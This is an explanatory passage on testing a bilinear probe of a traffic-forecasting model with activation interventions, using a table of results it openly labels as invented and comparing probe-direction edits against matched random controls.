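An intervention should start from a prediction about the model's output. Suppose sensor A is connected to B but not to C, which is equally far away. If the model uses the connection, a jam at A should lower the forecast speed at B more than at C. The researcher can check this by lowering the input speeds at A, but that wouldn't show whether the forecast depends on the features the probe reads.

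To test those features, the researcher can change A's vector $x$ so that the probe connects A to C instead of B. For a bilinear probe, the most efficient change is to add

$$t\,W(y_C - y_B)$$

where $y_B$ and $y_C$ are the vectors of B and C, and $t$ sets the size of the change. This raises the score for A and C, relative to the score for A and B, by $t\,\|W(y_C - y_B)\|^2$. If the model relies on the same features, the effect of the jam should shift from B to C. Invented results might look like this:

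| Change to A's vector | Slowdown at B (km/h) | Slowdown at C (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 |
| Towards C, using the probe | 6 | 8 |
| Random, same length, average of 100 | 10 | 4 |

Without any change, the slowdown at C is 9 km/h smaller than at B. With the probe's change, it is 2 km/h larger, a shift of 11 km/h. Random changes produce a shift of 3 km/h, so 8 km/h of the shift is specific to the probe's direction.

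The random changes must be the same length as the probe's change and apply to the same layer. They should also be in directions that affect the model's output, because comparing the probe's change with changes that have little effect would make the probe look better than it is. The differences between the vectors of other, randomly chosen sensors can provide such directions. A separate probe should confirm that A's vector still encodes the jam after the change, because a smaller slowdown at B could mean that the change erased this information.
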